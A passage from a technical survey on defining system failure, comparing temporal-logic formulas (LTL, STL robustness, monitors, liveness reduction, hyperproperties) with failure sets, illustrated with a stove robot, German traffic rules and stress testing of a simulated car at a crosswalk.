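
The sample came from people who already used verification tools, so it may overstate how much everyone else needs temporal operators. The researchers, their collaborators and their students also wrote 304 of the specifications. But response was still the most common pattern among the 251 written by other people.

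The catalogue was meant to help engineers write requirements that are hard to express in the logic. One of its examples is a rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. In LTL, this rule takes a long chain of nested "until" operators, which Dwyer and colleagues describe as difficult to read and even more difficult to write correctly. With the catalogue, an engineer can look up the pattern and fill in the events.

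### Runs that end

Only an endless run can violate the table's response, settling and recurrence formulas, but every simulation and recording ends. The usual convention for a finite run is that $\mathbf{G}$ covers the steps through the last one, $\mathbf{F}$ must come true by the last step, and $\mathbf{X}$ is false at the last step because no step follows.

Under this convention, two formulas that agree on every endless run can disagree on a finite one. The two versions of the stove rule can disagree on the run "kitchen, kitchen, away". The version with $\mathbf{X}$ accepts it because the robot has been away for only one step. The version with $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ rejects it if the analyst cuts the interval off at the end of the run, as Halder and colleagues do, because the robot does not return before then. For three-step runs that start in the kitchen, the stove model gives a failure probability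 of 0.024 with the $\mathbf{X}$ version and 0.154 with the $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ version.

Finite runs are a bigger problem for settling and recurrence, because without time bounds the two become the same requirement. If the robot is in the office at the last step, then at every earlier step it will eventually be in the office, so the recurrence formula holds. The settling formula $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{office}$ also holds, because the robot is always in the office from the last step on. If the robot is elsewhere at the last step, both formulas fail. Both therefore check only the final state. To test recurrence in a simulation, the analyst has to add a bound, such as a visit in every ten-minute period, and judge only the periods that end before the run does.

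### A number instead of a verdict

An STL formula can also show how close a run came to violating it. The robustness $\rho$ of a formula is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it, and its size measures by how much. (At exactly zero, the run is on the boundary.) The calculation starts from the basic statements and works outward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu\ge 0,\,t)&=\mu(s_t)\\
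\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big\{\rho(\psi,t'),\,\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big\}
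\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ is a function of the state, such as 50 minus the speed. An "and" takes the minimum because it is only as strong as its weaker part. "Always" works like an "and" over all moments, so it takes the value at the worst moment, and "eventually" works like an "or", so it takes the value at the best moment. For "until", we compute a result for each moment at which $\psi$ might come true and keep the best one.

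Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision as an STL formula. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(d_h<500\,\wedge\,d_v<100)$$

The robustness of $d_h<500$ is $500-d_h$, and that of $d_v<100$ is $100-d_v$. The "and" takes the smaller of these, and the negation turns the result into the larger of $d_h-500$ and $d_v-100$. This makes sense, because enough separation in one direction is all the aircraft need. Suppose a simulator records three moments of an encounter:

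| $d_h$ (feet) | $d_v$ (feet) | $d_h-500$ | $d_v-100$ | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 300 | −40 | 300 |
| 520 | 90 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the robustness is 20. At each moment the aircraft were too close in one direction, but never in both. A robustness of 20 means that the run would still satisfy the formula if every recorded distance were off by less than 20 feet. The value also depends on the units. A horizontal margin of 20 feet is larger than a vertical margin of 15 feet, but it is smaller as a share of the required separation (4 percent versus 15 percent). Analysts also use robustness to guide the search for failures.

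A run violates this formula exactly when the aircraft enter the set of states in which both distances are too small. The larger margin in the table is a margin function for that set, like those in reachability analysis, and the robustness is its smallest value along the run. Supporters of temporal logic can accept everything engineers do with failure sets and treat it as one pattern within a larger language: invariance, which here means never entering the failure set.

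### Traffic law as formulas

Temporal logic has many uses in road traffic, because lawmakers have already written rules about yielding, stopping and keeping one's distance, though not for machines. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues point out in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that the law uses vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance", while a monitor measures positions, speeds and accelerations. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) therefore start with a legal study of each rule before writing it in LTL.

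Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German motorways. They drew on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then translated it into metric temporal logic, a relative of STL with time bounds but without real-valued signals. In slightly simplified form, their rule on following distance is

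$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{vehicle ahead}\,\wedge\,\neg\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in begins})\rightarrow\text{safe distance}\big)$$

The operator $\mathbf{O}$, "once", refers to the past. If another vehicle cuts in, the driver behind has three seconds to restore a safe distance. A snapshot of the road is not enough to check this rule, because two cars with identical positions and speeds may differ in whether they are breaking it if a vehicle cut in front of one two seconds ago and in front of the other four seconds ago.

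For the safe distance itself, Maierhofer and colleagues compare how far each vehicle would travel if both braked as hard as possible:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_p^2}{2a_p}+v\,t_d$$

Here $v$ and $a$ are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle behind, $v_p$ and $a_p$ are those of the vehicle in front, and $t_d$ is the reaction time. The paper sets $a$ to 10 m/s², $a_p$ to 10.5 m/s² and $t_d$ to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 meters. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 32 meters. The formula makes the law precise, but somebody has to choose the braking and reaction-time values, and that choice can determine whether a driver is breaking the law.

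Maierhofer and colleagues then checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded by drone on German highways, each for several seconds. Only 62.9 percent kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9 percent kept to the speed limits, and 36.6 percent obeyed all the rules tested. Some other rules had perfect scores only because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned around or reversed. These were ordinary drivers, so either most people break the law within seconds or the formal rules are stricter than the law as people practice it.

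Researchers have since covered more driving situations. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) lists earlier work on lane changes, overtaking, two-way roads and intersections, though only two of those projects used court decisions and feedback from lawyers. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses STL to define the dangerous highway situations that an international standard describes. Researchers have also written traffic rules for ships in temporal logic, according to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026).

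Checking automated vehicles against such rules can explain a crash as well as detect it. *μDrive* (2024) presents a tool that lets users impose their own driving rules, and reports the robustness of each traffic law for Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in simulation. Two scenarios ended in accidents, and inspection traced both to violations of laws that require turning vehicles to give way. Apollo yielded when the tool intervened. A failure set of collisions would have included both crashes but would not have shown which vehicle had to yield.

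The most telling recent results come from checks that do not depend on hand-written formulas. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads with simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Experts confirmed that 85 percent of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and that more than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. These figures give the share of systems that broke a rule at least once under provocation, so they would probably be lower in ordinary driving.

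*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested in simulation whether planners obey traffic signs across 29 types of scenario. Standard planners scored between 2.9 and 9.0 percent on its overall measure of success. One of them reached 72.3 percent after further training aimed at the rules, and most of its remaining failures were errors in following the route rather than in recognizing the rule. Training for general driving skill evidently does not teach a planner to obey signs, and an analyst who counts only collisions could miss this.

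Jian and colleagues chose not to use temporal logic. They argue that experts need too much time to write the formulas and that keeping them up to date takes a lot of work, since laws change and differ between places. Instead, they had a language model derive the requirements from the text of the law. Compared with requirements that people had derived by hand, its output scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of shared wording, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a larger one might do better. Language models may also reduce the work of writing temporal logic formulas. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a system called TR2MTL that uses one to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

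### Small violations and large ones

By the motorway rules above, 63 percent of drivers failed. That result puts drivers slightly over the speed limit in the same class as those tailgating a truck. Rules can also conflict. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and matching the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident. If every option breaks some rule, a formula that joins all the rules with "and" rejects every option without ranking them.

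Using robustness partly resolves this objection, since robustness is more negative for larger violations. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* caps the value at zero, so that all lawful runs score the same and worse violations still score lower. Without the cap, a planner would score higher for staying 30 meters from another car than for staying 20, even when 20 is enough.

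However, standard robustness measures violations in the units of the signal and ignores how long they last. Suppose a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in 100 seconds. If the closest it gets in that time is 14 feet, the robustness is −4, whether it arrives a second late or never arrives. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

No such measure can settle whether driving five miles per hour too fast is worse than drifting half a meter over a lane marking, so people have to rank the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that combines STL with ranked rules, gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules a run breaks. In its example, a collision has a weight of $2^3$ and too little clearance on the right has a weight of $2^0$, so a run with both scores 9. If four rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1,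 breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together.

Halder and colleagues compare runs in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. A lower rule matters only if the runs tie on every rule above it. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. A path that hits something ranks last, however much progress it makes. Among the paths that pass the obstacle safely, the one that returns to its lane ranks above two that never do. To find such paths with an ordinary optimizer, the researchers round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the top rule in the leading digits. If each rule had ten levels, then levels 0, 3 and 1 would become 031, and the optimizer would choose the path with the smallest number.

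A planner also has to choose before it knows what other people will do. In Wongpiromsarn's method, each plan leads to a range of possible violations of each rule, and a risk measure turns that range into one number. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of no violation and a 10 percent chance of a violation of size 10, while plan B always leads to a violation of size 1. The average is 1 for both. The worst case is 10 for A and 1 for B, so a cautious designer would choose B. The value at risk at the 90 percent level is the smallest number that the violation has at least a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. It is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it ranks A first and does not count A's bad case. The conditional value at risk averages over the worst tenth of cases, which gives 10 for A and 1 for B, so it ranks B first.

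Wongpiromsarn subtracts a tolerance from the risk and treats any negative result as zero, so that a tiny improvement on an important rule does not override every lower-ranked rule. The method also lets two rules, such as protecting property and protecting animals, remain unranked relative to each other when nobody can say which matters more.

Ranking and risk measures are additions to temporal logic and work equally well with failure sets. Wongpiromsarn defines a rule as any function that gives zero for a compliant run and a larger number for a worse one. The function could be the kinetic energy of the impact for a collision, or the negative part of an STL formula's robustness for a missed duty. A designer can put both rules in the same ranking.

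## Whether a temporal formula can be turned into a failure set

Advocates of each approach claim that it covers the other, temporal logic through its invariance pattern and failure sets through counters and clocks added to the state. If adding memory to the state always works, the two definitions differ only in notation. It works for safety properties, although the enlarged state space can be huge. It also works for liveness properties in finite models, but the resulting failure set depends on the system as well as the requirement. Some requirements fit neither definition.

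### A monitor for the stove rule

A crude way to turn any safety property into a failure set is to include the whole history of the run in the state and let the failure set contain every history that begins with a bad prefix. This hardly helps with calculation, because no state would occur twice and the table of probabilities would need a column for every possible history. Most requirements depend on much less of the past. For the stove rule, which forbids three steps away in a row, the state only has to include how long the current absence has lasted and whether the robot has already broken the rule.

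A monitor stores this information. It is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each observation:

| Monitor state | Next state if the robot is away | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | error | 0 |
| error | error | error |

The error state is permanent.

The product is the system and the monitor running together, and its state is the pair of their states. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the construction for Markov chains, which are models like that of the stove, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The system's part of the pair changes with the same probabilities as before, and the monitor's part follows from its table. Each run of the system therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability.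 For any safety formula $\varphi$ with a finite monitor,

$$P(\text{the run satisfies }\varphi)=1-P(\text{the product enters an error state})$$

Verification without probabilities uses the same idea. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Verification*, reduces checking a safety property to determining whether the product can reach an error state.

For the stove, three system states and four monitor states make twelve pairs. A run that starts in the kitchen can reach only four of them without breaking the rule: "kitchen, 0", "away, 1", "away, 2" and "fire, 0". We can merge all the pairs with a monitor in the error state into a single failure state. The recursion for failure sets then applies without any change, and gives these probabilities of breaking the rule:

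| Steps left | From "kitchen, 0" | From "away, 1" | From "away, 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.0240 | 0.2401 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.0456 | 0.2521 | 0.5020 |

The old state "away" now has two columns because the risk of breaking the rule depends on how long the robot has been gone. The original model needed only one column because the risk of a fire does not depend on that time.

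### Absences and fires

The product contains both failures that a manufacturer might care about, so we can compare their probabilities on a single trip out of the kitchen. A trip begins when the robot arrives in "away" and ends when it returns or a fire starts. The robot breaks the rule if it stays away for two more steps, which has probability 0.49² = 0.2401. A fire can start after one step away, with probability 0.01, or after two, with probability 0.49 × 0.01, and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.0196.

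| | The trip ends in a fire | The robot returns |
|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks the rule | 0.0047 | 0.2354 |
| The robot keeps the rule | 0.0149 | 0.7450 |

Breaking the rule and causing a fire can each happen without the other. About 76 percent of fires (0.0149 out of 0.0196) start before the robot has broken the rule, and about 98 percent of the trips that break the rule end without a fire. Over 100 steps starting in the kitchen, the robot has about an 85 percent chance of breaking the rule and a 15 percent chance of causing a fire.

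Translating the rule into a failure set therefore does not bring it closer to the fire definition. The rule is also a poor substitute for that definition. Suppose a designer changed the policy so that the robot always came back after two steps away, unless a fire started first. The robot would never break the rule, but the chance of a fire on each trip would fall only from 0.0196 to 0.0149. A designer who wants to prevent fires would do better to have the robot make fewer trips or turn off the stove.

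### How large a monitor can get

Every safety formula in LTL has a finite monitor, but the monitor may be enormous. Kupferman and Vardi prove this with an example, which we restate as a rule about codes. A system issues codes of $n$ binary digits, and immediately after its first reset it must issue a code it has not used before. If it has already used every code when the reset comes, it can no longer obey the rule, so the run up to that point is a bad prefix. To recognize this at once, a monitor must track which codes the system has used. There are $2^n$ codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of used codes, which is 256 sets for three digits and more than four billion for five.

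The formula for this rule has a length roughly proportional to $n^2$, so even a short formula can require a huge monitor. Kupferman and Vardi show that, for any safety formula, where $n$ is now the formula's length, an automaton that recognizes every bad prefix needs at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, and that some formulas need at least $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}}$. Here $O(n)$ grows no faster than in proportion to $n$, and $\Omega(\sqrt n)$ grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

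These are worst cases, and the formulas that engineers usually write need far less memory. A rule against being away for $k$ steps in a row needs $k+1$ monitor states. The rule that a robot must check the label before it hands over a drug needs three: not yet checked, checked and error. If an alarm must sound within 10 seconds of smoke and each step of the model lasts one second, 12 states are enough, because the monitor only has to track the oldest smoke not yet followed by an alarm. Exact delays need more states. If every request must get a reply exactly $k$ steps later, the monitor has to store which of the last $k$ steps had a request, which takes about a thousand states for a delay of 10 steps and about a billion for 30.

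An analyst can also save memory by accepting later detection of violations. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "fine" if it recognizes at least one bad prefix of every violating run, though not necessarily the shortest. Such an automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess, and it detects a violation if any sequence of guesses leads to one. In the example with the codes, it can guess which code the system will reuse, store only that code and compare it with the one issued after the reset. The number of states is then exponential in $n$ instead of doubly exponential. The automaton reports the violation a few steps late, which makes little difference to someone looking for bugs.

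For natural safety formulas, Kupferman and Vardi build a fine automaton by slightly changing the automaton that verifiers already use for LTL. The resulting automaton is at most exponential in the length of the formula. By "natural" they mean that a violation of the formula is plain from what happened in the run. The formula $\mathbf{G}(p\vee(\mathbf{X}q\wedge\mathbf{X}\neg q))$ is not natural. It is equivalent to $\mathbf{G}\,p$, because $q$ cannot be both true and false at the next step, but a reader has to notice this contradiction to understand why a single state without $p$ violates the formula. Kupferman and Vardi left open whether the more convoluted safety formulas also have small fine automata. Kupferman and Lampert later proved, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, that an exponential number of states is enough for every safety formula in LTL.

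Guessing helps with verification but does not directly help with computing a probability. A guess is not a random event in the model, so the product would no longer be a Markov chain. Making the monitor deterministic can bring back the second exponential. Simulation largely avoids this problem because a tester following a single run does not have to build the whole monitor. The tester only needs to keep a list of the monitor states that some sequence of guesses could have reached, and update it at every step.

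The sizes of the monitors also multiply when rules are combined. Ten rules with four monitor states each have about a million combinations, and the product may have to include all of them for every state of the system. A model with a trillion states is already too large for an exact table, but the monitors make approximation harder too.

Signal temporal logic adds real-valued clocks and scores. This creates a problem for reinforcement learning, because standard methods assume that the reward depends on the current state, whereas the robustness score depends on the history of the run. Earlier researchers added past states to the current one, which becomes impractical when the formula covers a long period. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead translates the formula into an automaton with a clock, and adds the automaton's current locations and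 clock readings to the state. In the paper's simulations, this method learned faster than existing ones and its policies satisfied long-horizon formulas more often. The engineer writes the formula, and the software works out which memory to add.

### Violations that never end

A liveness property has no bad prefix, so a monitor for it cannot have an error state of this kind. Alur and Tinelli, in *Liveness Requirements Part II*, give the example of a railway signal that must eventually turn green whenever a train is waiting. A run violates this rule if a train waits and the signal stays red forever.

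A verifier with access to the model can find such a violation by looking for a loop. If the system can return to an earlier state while the train waits and the signal stays red, it can repeat that loop forever. In a model with finitely many states, every violation of a simple "eventually" requirement contains a loop, because an endless run has to visit some state twice.

Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, use this fact to turn liveness into a question about reaching a state. Suppose that $p$ must eventually happen. They add to the model a memory that can hold one state and a flag that records whether $p$ has happened. The model can copy its current state into the memory only once, at a step the search chooses freely. A run fails if it returns to the saved state while the flag is still off. This happens after finitely many steps, and the states in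 which it happens form an ordinary failure set.

For example, a stove robot starts in "away" and must eventually return to the kitchen. The search saves "away" at the first step and the robot stays away at the second, so the current state equals the saved one with the flag still off. The verifier reports a violation, which corresponds to the endless run "away, away, away, ...".

The method makes the model larger. The original has $|S|$ states, the memory holds one of these or is empty, and the flag has two positions, so the new model has $2\,|S|\,(|S|+1)$ states. That is 24 states if the original has three, and about two trillion if it has a million. Biere and colleagues tested the method on the part of the FireWire standard that makes connected devices elect a leader. Checking a correct version of the protocol took between 3.5 and 6 times as long as with a conventional liveness checker,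 and checking a version with a bug took up to about 3 times as long. However, the method let engineers use tools built only for safety properties, and these tools found the shortest counterexamples. Biere and colleagues also extend the method to fairness assumptions, such as that every process gets its turn again and again, and through these to all of LTL.

They also mention a simpler translation. In a model with $|S|$ states, if $p$ eventually happens on every run, it happens within $|S|$ steps on every run. An analyst can therefore replace "eventually" with a deadline of $|S|$ steps without changing whether the property holds on every run. This deadline is useful in a proof, but it doesn't help a designer decide how quickly a fire alarm should sound.

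### The probability of a liveness property

The run in which the robot stays away forever exists in the model, but its probability is zero because 0.49ⁿ approaches zero as n grows. A verifier counts this run as a violation even though it adds nothing to the probability of failure. To calculate the probability of a liveness property, we therefore need to know where runs end up in the long term.

In a finite Markov chain, we call a group of states closed, or a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), if a run can get from any state in the group to any other but can never leave the group. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the standard result that, with probability 1, a run enters a closed group and then visits every state in it infinitely often. So once a run is in a closed group, we know which states it will keep visiting and which it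 will never visit again.

For a general LTL formula, the analyst first combines the chain with a deterministic Rabin automaton, a monitor for endless runs. This automaton has a list of pairs of state sets instead of an error state. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second set only finitely often. A closed group of the product is good if, for at least one pair, it contains a state from the first set and none from the second. All other closed groups are bad. As *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) explains, the probability that a run satisfies the formula equals the probability that the product reaches a good group, so the bad groups together form a failure set. The worst case again requires a lot of computation, because the number of states in the Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential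 in the length of the formula.

In the stove model, the only closed group is "fire". A run ends there with probability 1, so the probability that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever is 0.

For a less gloomy example, suppose that at each step in the kitchen the robot has a 5 percent chance of turning the stove off for good, and an 85 percent chance, instead of 90, of staying in the kitchen with the stove on. There are now two closed groups, "off" and "fire". The requirement $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{off}$ holds if the run reaches "off". Let $p$ be the probability of this from the kitchen and $a$ the probability from "away":

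$$p=0.85\,p+0.1\,a+0.05,\qquad a=0.5\,p+0.49\,a$$

The solution is $p\approx0.962$, so about 3.8 percent of runs end in a fire. This is the same kind of calculation as for an ordinary failure set without a time limit.

The monitor for the three-step safety rule follows from the formula alone and so works for any robot, but the closed groups used for a liveness formula also depend on which transitions the system can make. If firefighters in the original stove model had one chance in a million at each step of putting out the fire and letting the robot back into the kitchen, all three states would form one closed group. The probability that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen would then rise from 0 to 1, although almost nothing would change in practice, since a fire would still last a million steps on average. An analyst who translates a liveness formula this way has to find the failure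 set again whenever a change to the policy adds or removes a possible transition, and the result may also have little bearing on any period that people care about.

### Infinite state spaces and black boxes

Both translations rely on the model having finitely many states. If a robot drives away from the kitchen in a straight line forever, it never returns, but it also never visits the same position twice. A search for loops would therefore find nothing, which would wrongly imply that the robot always comes back.

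This happens in real software too. In *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic*, Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues study a protocol in which processes take numbered tickets and wait for their turn to use a shared resource. The ticket numbers grow without limit, so if a bug lets new processes jump the queue, an old one may wait forever without the system ever repeating a state. They repair the loop search by comparing only a finite part of each state, chosen separately for each run so that the absence of a loop does prove the property. They believe this method produced the first computer-checked liveness proofs for two protocols.

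*Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) criticizes this approach for making users reason about a complicated copy of the system that tracks repeated states. It instead assumes that a violating run exists and shows that the run would have to end, which is a contradiction because violations of liveness are endless. In the ticket protocol, suppose a process waits forever. The number of tickets ahead of it never rises, and it falls whenever another process finishes. That number cannot fall forever, so the run cannot continue, provided that every process keeps getting a chance to act. The method handles this condition with timers that count down to a process's next action. A computer checks each step of the proof, but a person has to supply the quantities that decrease. The method proves the property without defining a failure set that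 an algorithm could search for.

In an infinite model, whether a robot reaches a state with probability 1 can also depend on how likely each transition is, not only on which transitions are possible. Suppose that a robot on an endless corridor moves one meter away from the kitchen with probability 0.6 and one meter closer with probability 0.4. It can get from any position to any other, so the whole corridor is one closed group. In a finite model, this would guarantee that the robot returns to the kitchen. Here, a robot one meter from the kitchen has only a two-thirds chance of ever coming back. If both probabilities were 0.5, it would return with probability 1.

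Black-box testing has a more basic problem. As Tripakis points out, a verifier can reason about infinite runs because it knows the system's transitions, whereas someone monitoring a black box sees only what has happened so far. Ordinary monitors for LTL answer "true", "false" or "inconclusive". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites an earlier finding that for 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns, the monitor always answers "inconclusive", whatever the system does. One of these is the response pattern.

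Fischer shows that a monitor can do better if the system is a finite Markov chain and the analyst knows a lower bound on its transition probabilities. The monitor observes the system's states but has no other information about the chain, not even its size. It builds a chain from the states and transitions seen so far and answers as if this were the whole system. It also reports its confidence, based on how much better this chain explains the observations than any chain that would give the opposite answer.

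In the stove example, no transition has a probability below 0.01. Suppose the robot has been in "away" at 500 steps and no fire has ever followed. If "away" had a transition to some unseen state with probability 0.01, the chance of missing it 500 times would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The monitor would therefore report with fair confidence that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen. If a fire then started and continued, the answer would switch to "false" and stay there. Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the answer eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit. But nobody can tell from the answer alone whether this has happened yet, and without the lower limit on the probabilities, even a very long record could not rule out a rare transition to disaster.

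### Requirements on possible futures and on several runs

Some requirements concern what could happen, as well as what does. An example is that recovery must always remain possible, or for the stove robot, that there must always be some way back to the kitchen. Branching-time logic can express this because its formulas describe the tree of possible futures from each state. In computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known logic of this kind, the requirement is

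$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{E}\mathbf{F}\,\text{kitchen}$$

$\mathbf{A}$ means "on all paths" and $\mathbf{E}$ means "on at least one path". The formula therefore requires at least one path to the kitchen from every state the system can reach.

No LTL formula can express that return to the kitchen always remains possible. Suppose two robots both start in "away". At each step, the first can stay there or return to the kitchen. The second is behind a locked door and has to stay. If some LTL formula held for exactly those systems in which return always remains possible, it would hold for every run of the first robot, including the one in which the robot stays away forever. That is also the second robot's only run, so the formula would hold for the second robot too, even though it can never return. A failure set based on the robot's location can't distinguish the two robots either, because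 both are in "away".

An analyst who has the full model can still compute the states from which no path leads back and put them in a failure set, much as engineers do with the states from which a car can no longer stop in time. In the stove model, this set contains only "fire". Like the closed groups, the set depends on the particular system, and adding a fire extinguisher might leave it empty.

A single test run cannot show whether the recovery requirement holds. If a tester can save the simulator's state and restart from it, one successful return proves that recovery was possible from that state, but repeated failed attempts do not prove that it was impossible. Under Kupferman and Vardi's extension of safety to branching time, a property is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite part that cannot be extended to a tree that satisfies it. The recovery requirement is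 not a safety property in this sense, because any finite part of a tree can be extended to include a way back.

Other requirements, called hyperproperties, compare several runs. Suppose that a care robot must respond to a fall equally quickly whatever insurance the patient has. A robot that always arrives in two minutes meets this requirement, and so does one that always takes ten. A third robot takes two minutes for patients with private insurance and ten for everyone else. It violates the requirement, yet each of its runs could have come from one of the first two robots. A definition that checks runs one at a time, whether it uses a failure set or a temporal formula, therefore cannot accept the first two robots and reject the third.

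A familiar way to partly solve this problem is to run two copies of the robot side by side, with patients who differ only in their insurance, and treat the pair as a single system. A difference in response times is then an ordinary failure of the combined system, which has the square of the original number of states.

Running two copies is not enough if the robot's behavior is random, because two fair runs may differ by chance. The requirement must instead compare probabilities, for example that both groups of patients have the same chance of getting help within two minutes. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies such requirements for systems in which a policy chooses the actions, and *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) applies them to planning. The planning paper still computes each individual probability, that of an LTL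 formula in a Markov chain, by forming a product and calculating the chance of reaching a set of states.

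## What a search for failures finds under each definition

An analyst can often turn a temporal formula into a failure set, but a falsifier needs more than a verdict on each run. When failures are rare, a search that learns only "failed" or "did not fail" is little better than guessing. Testers therefore convert the definition of failure into a cost, a number that falls as a run gets closer to failing, and use an optimizer to look for disturbances that make it small:

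$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\; c\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

When the failure set consists of collisions, the search usually minimizes the miss distance. It usually minimizes robustness if failure is defined by a temporal logic formula, as Corso and colleagues explain in their survey. The search simulates a batch of runs, slightly changes the disturbances in the most promising ones, and simulates those, repeating the process until a run fails or it reaches its simulation limit.

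The cost function determines which runs count as promising. Suppose a simulator produces two runs in which one car follows another. In the first, both cars are stopped in a traffic jam, 2 meters apart. In the second, they are driving at 30 m/s, 10 meters apart. The German rule on following distance requires about 11 meters at that speed and, by the same formula, zero at a standstill.

| Run | Miss distance | Required distance | Robustness of the rule |
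|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 2 m | 0 m | 2 |
| Motorway | 10 m | about 11 m | about −1 |

A search for collisions continues from the traffic jam by closing the last two meters, and may end with a collision at walking pace. A search for violations of the rule has already found one in the motorway run, although nobody was hurt.

### A car at a crosswalk

Two studies of a simulated car show how much the definition of failure and the cost function can each change the results. Both used adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues built for aircraft and which searches for likely failures rather than any failure.

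Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, had a car approach a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road. The car followed a standard driving model, which they had adapted to keep a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road. It ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the curb. The search controlled how each pedestrian accelerated and how much noise the car's sensors added to the pedestrian's position and velocity. The failure set $E$ contained every collision, and the search tried to maximize the sum of these rewards:

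$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run has reached } E\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without reaching } E\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance in meters between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how far the disturbance at that step is from the average one. A run that ends with the pedestrian 5 meters away loses 15,000 points, while one that ends 1 meter away loses 11,000. This difference leads the search, in its early attempts, to bring the pedestrian closer to the car. Once the search can produce collisions, the last line favors collisions that need the least unusual behavior.

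Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning, from three starting positions. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward | To blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
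| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

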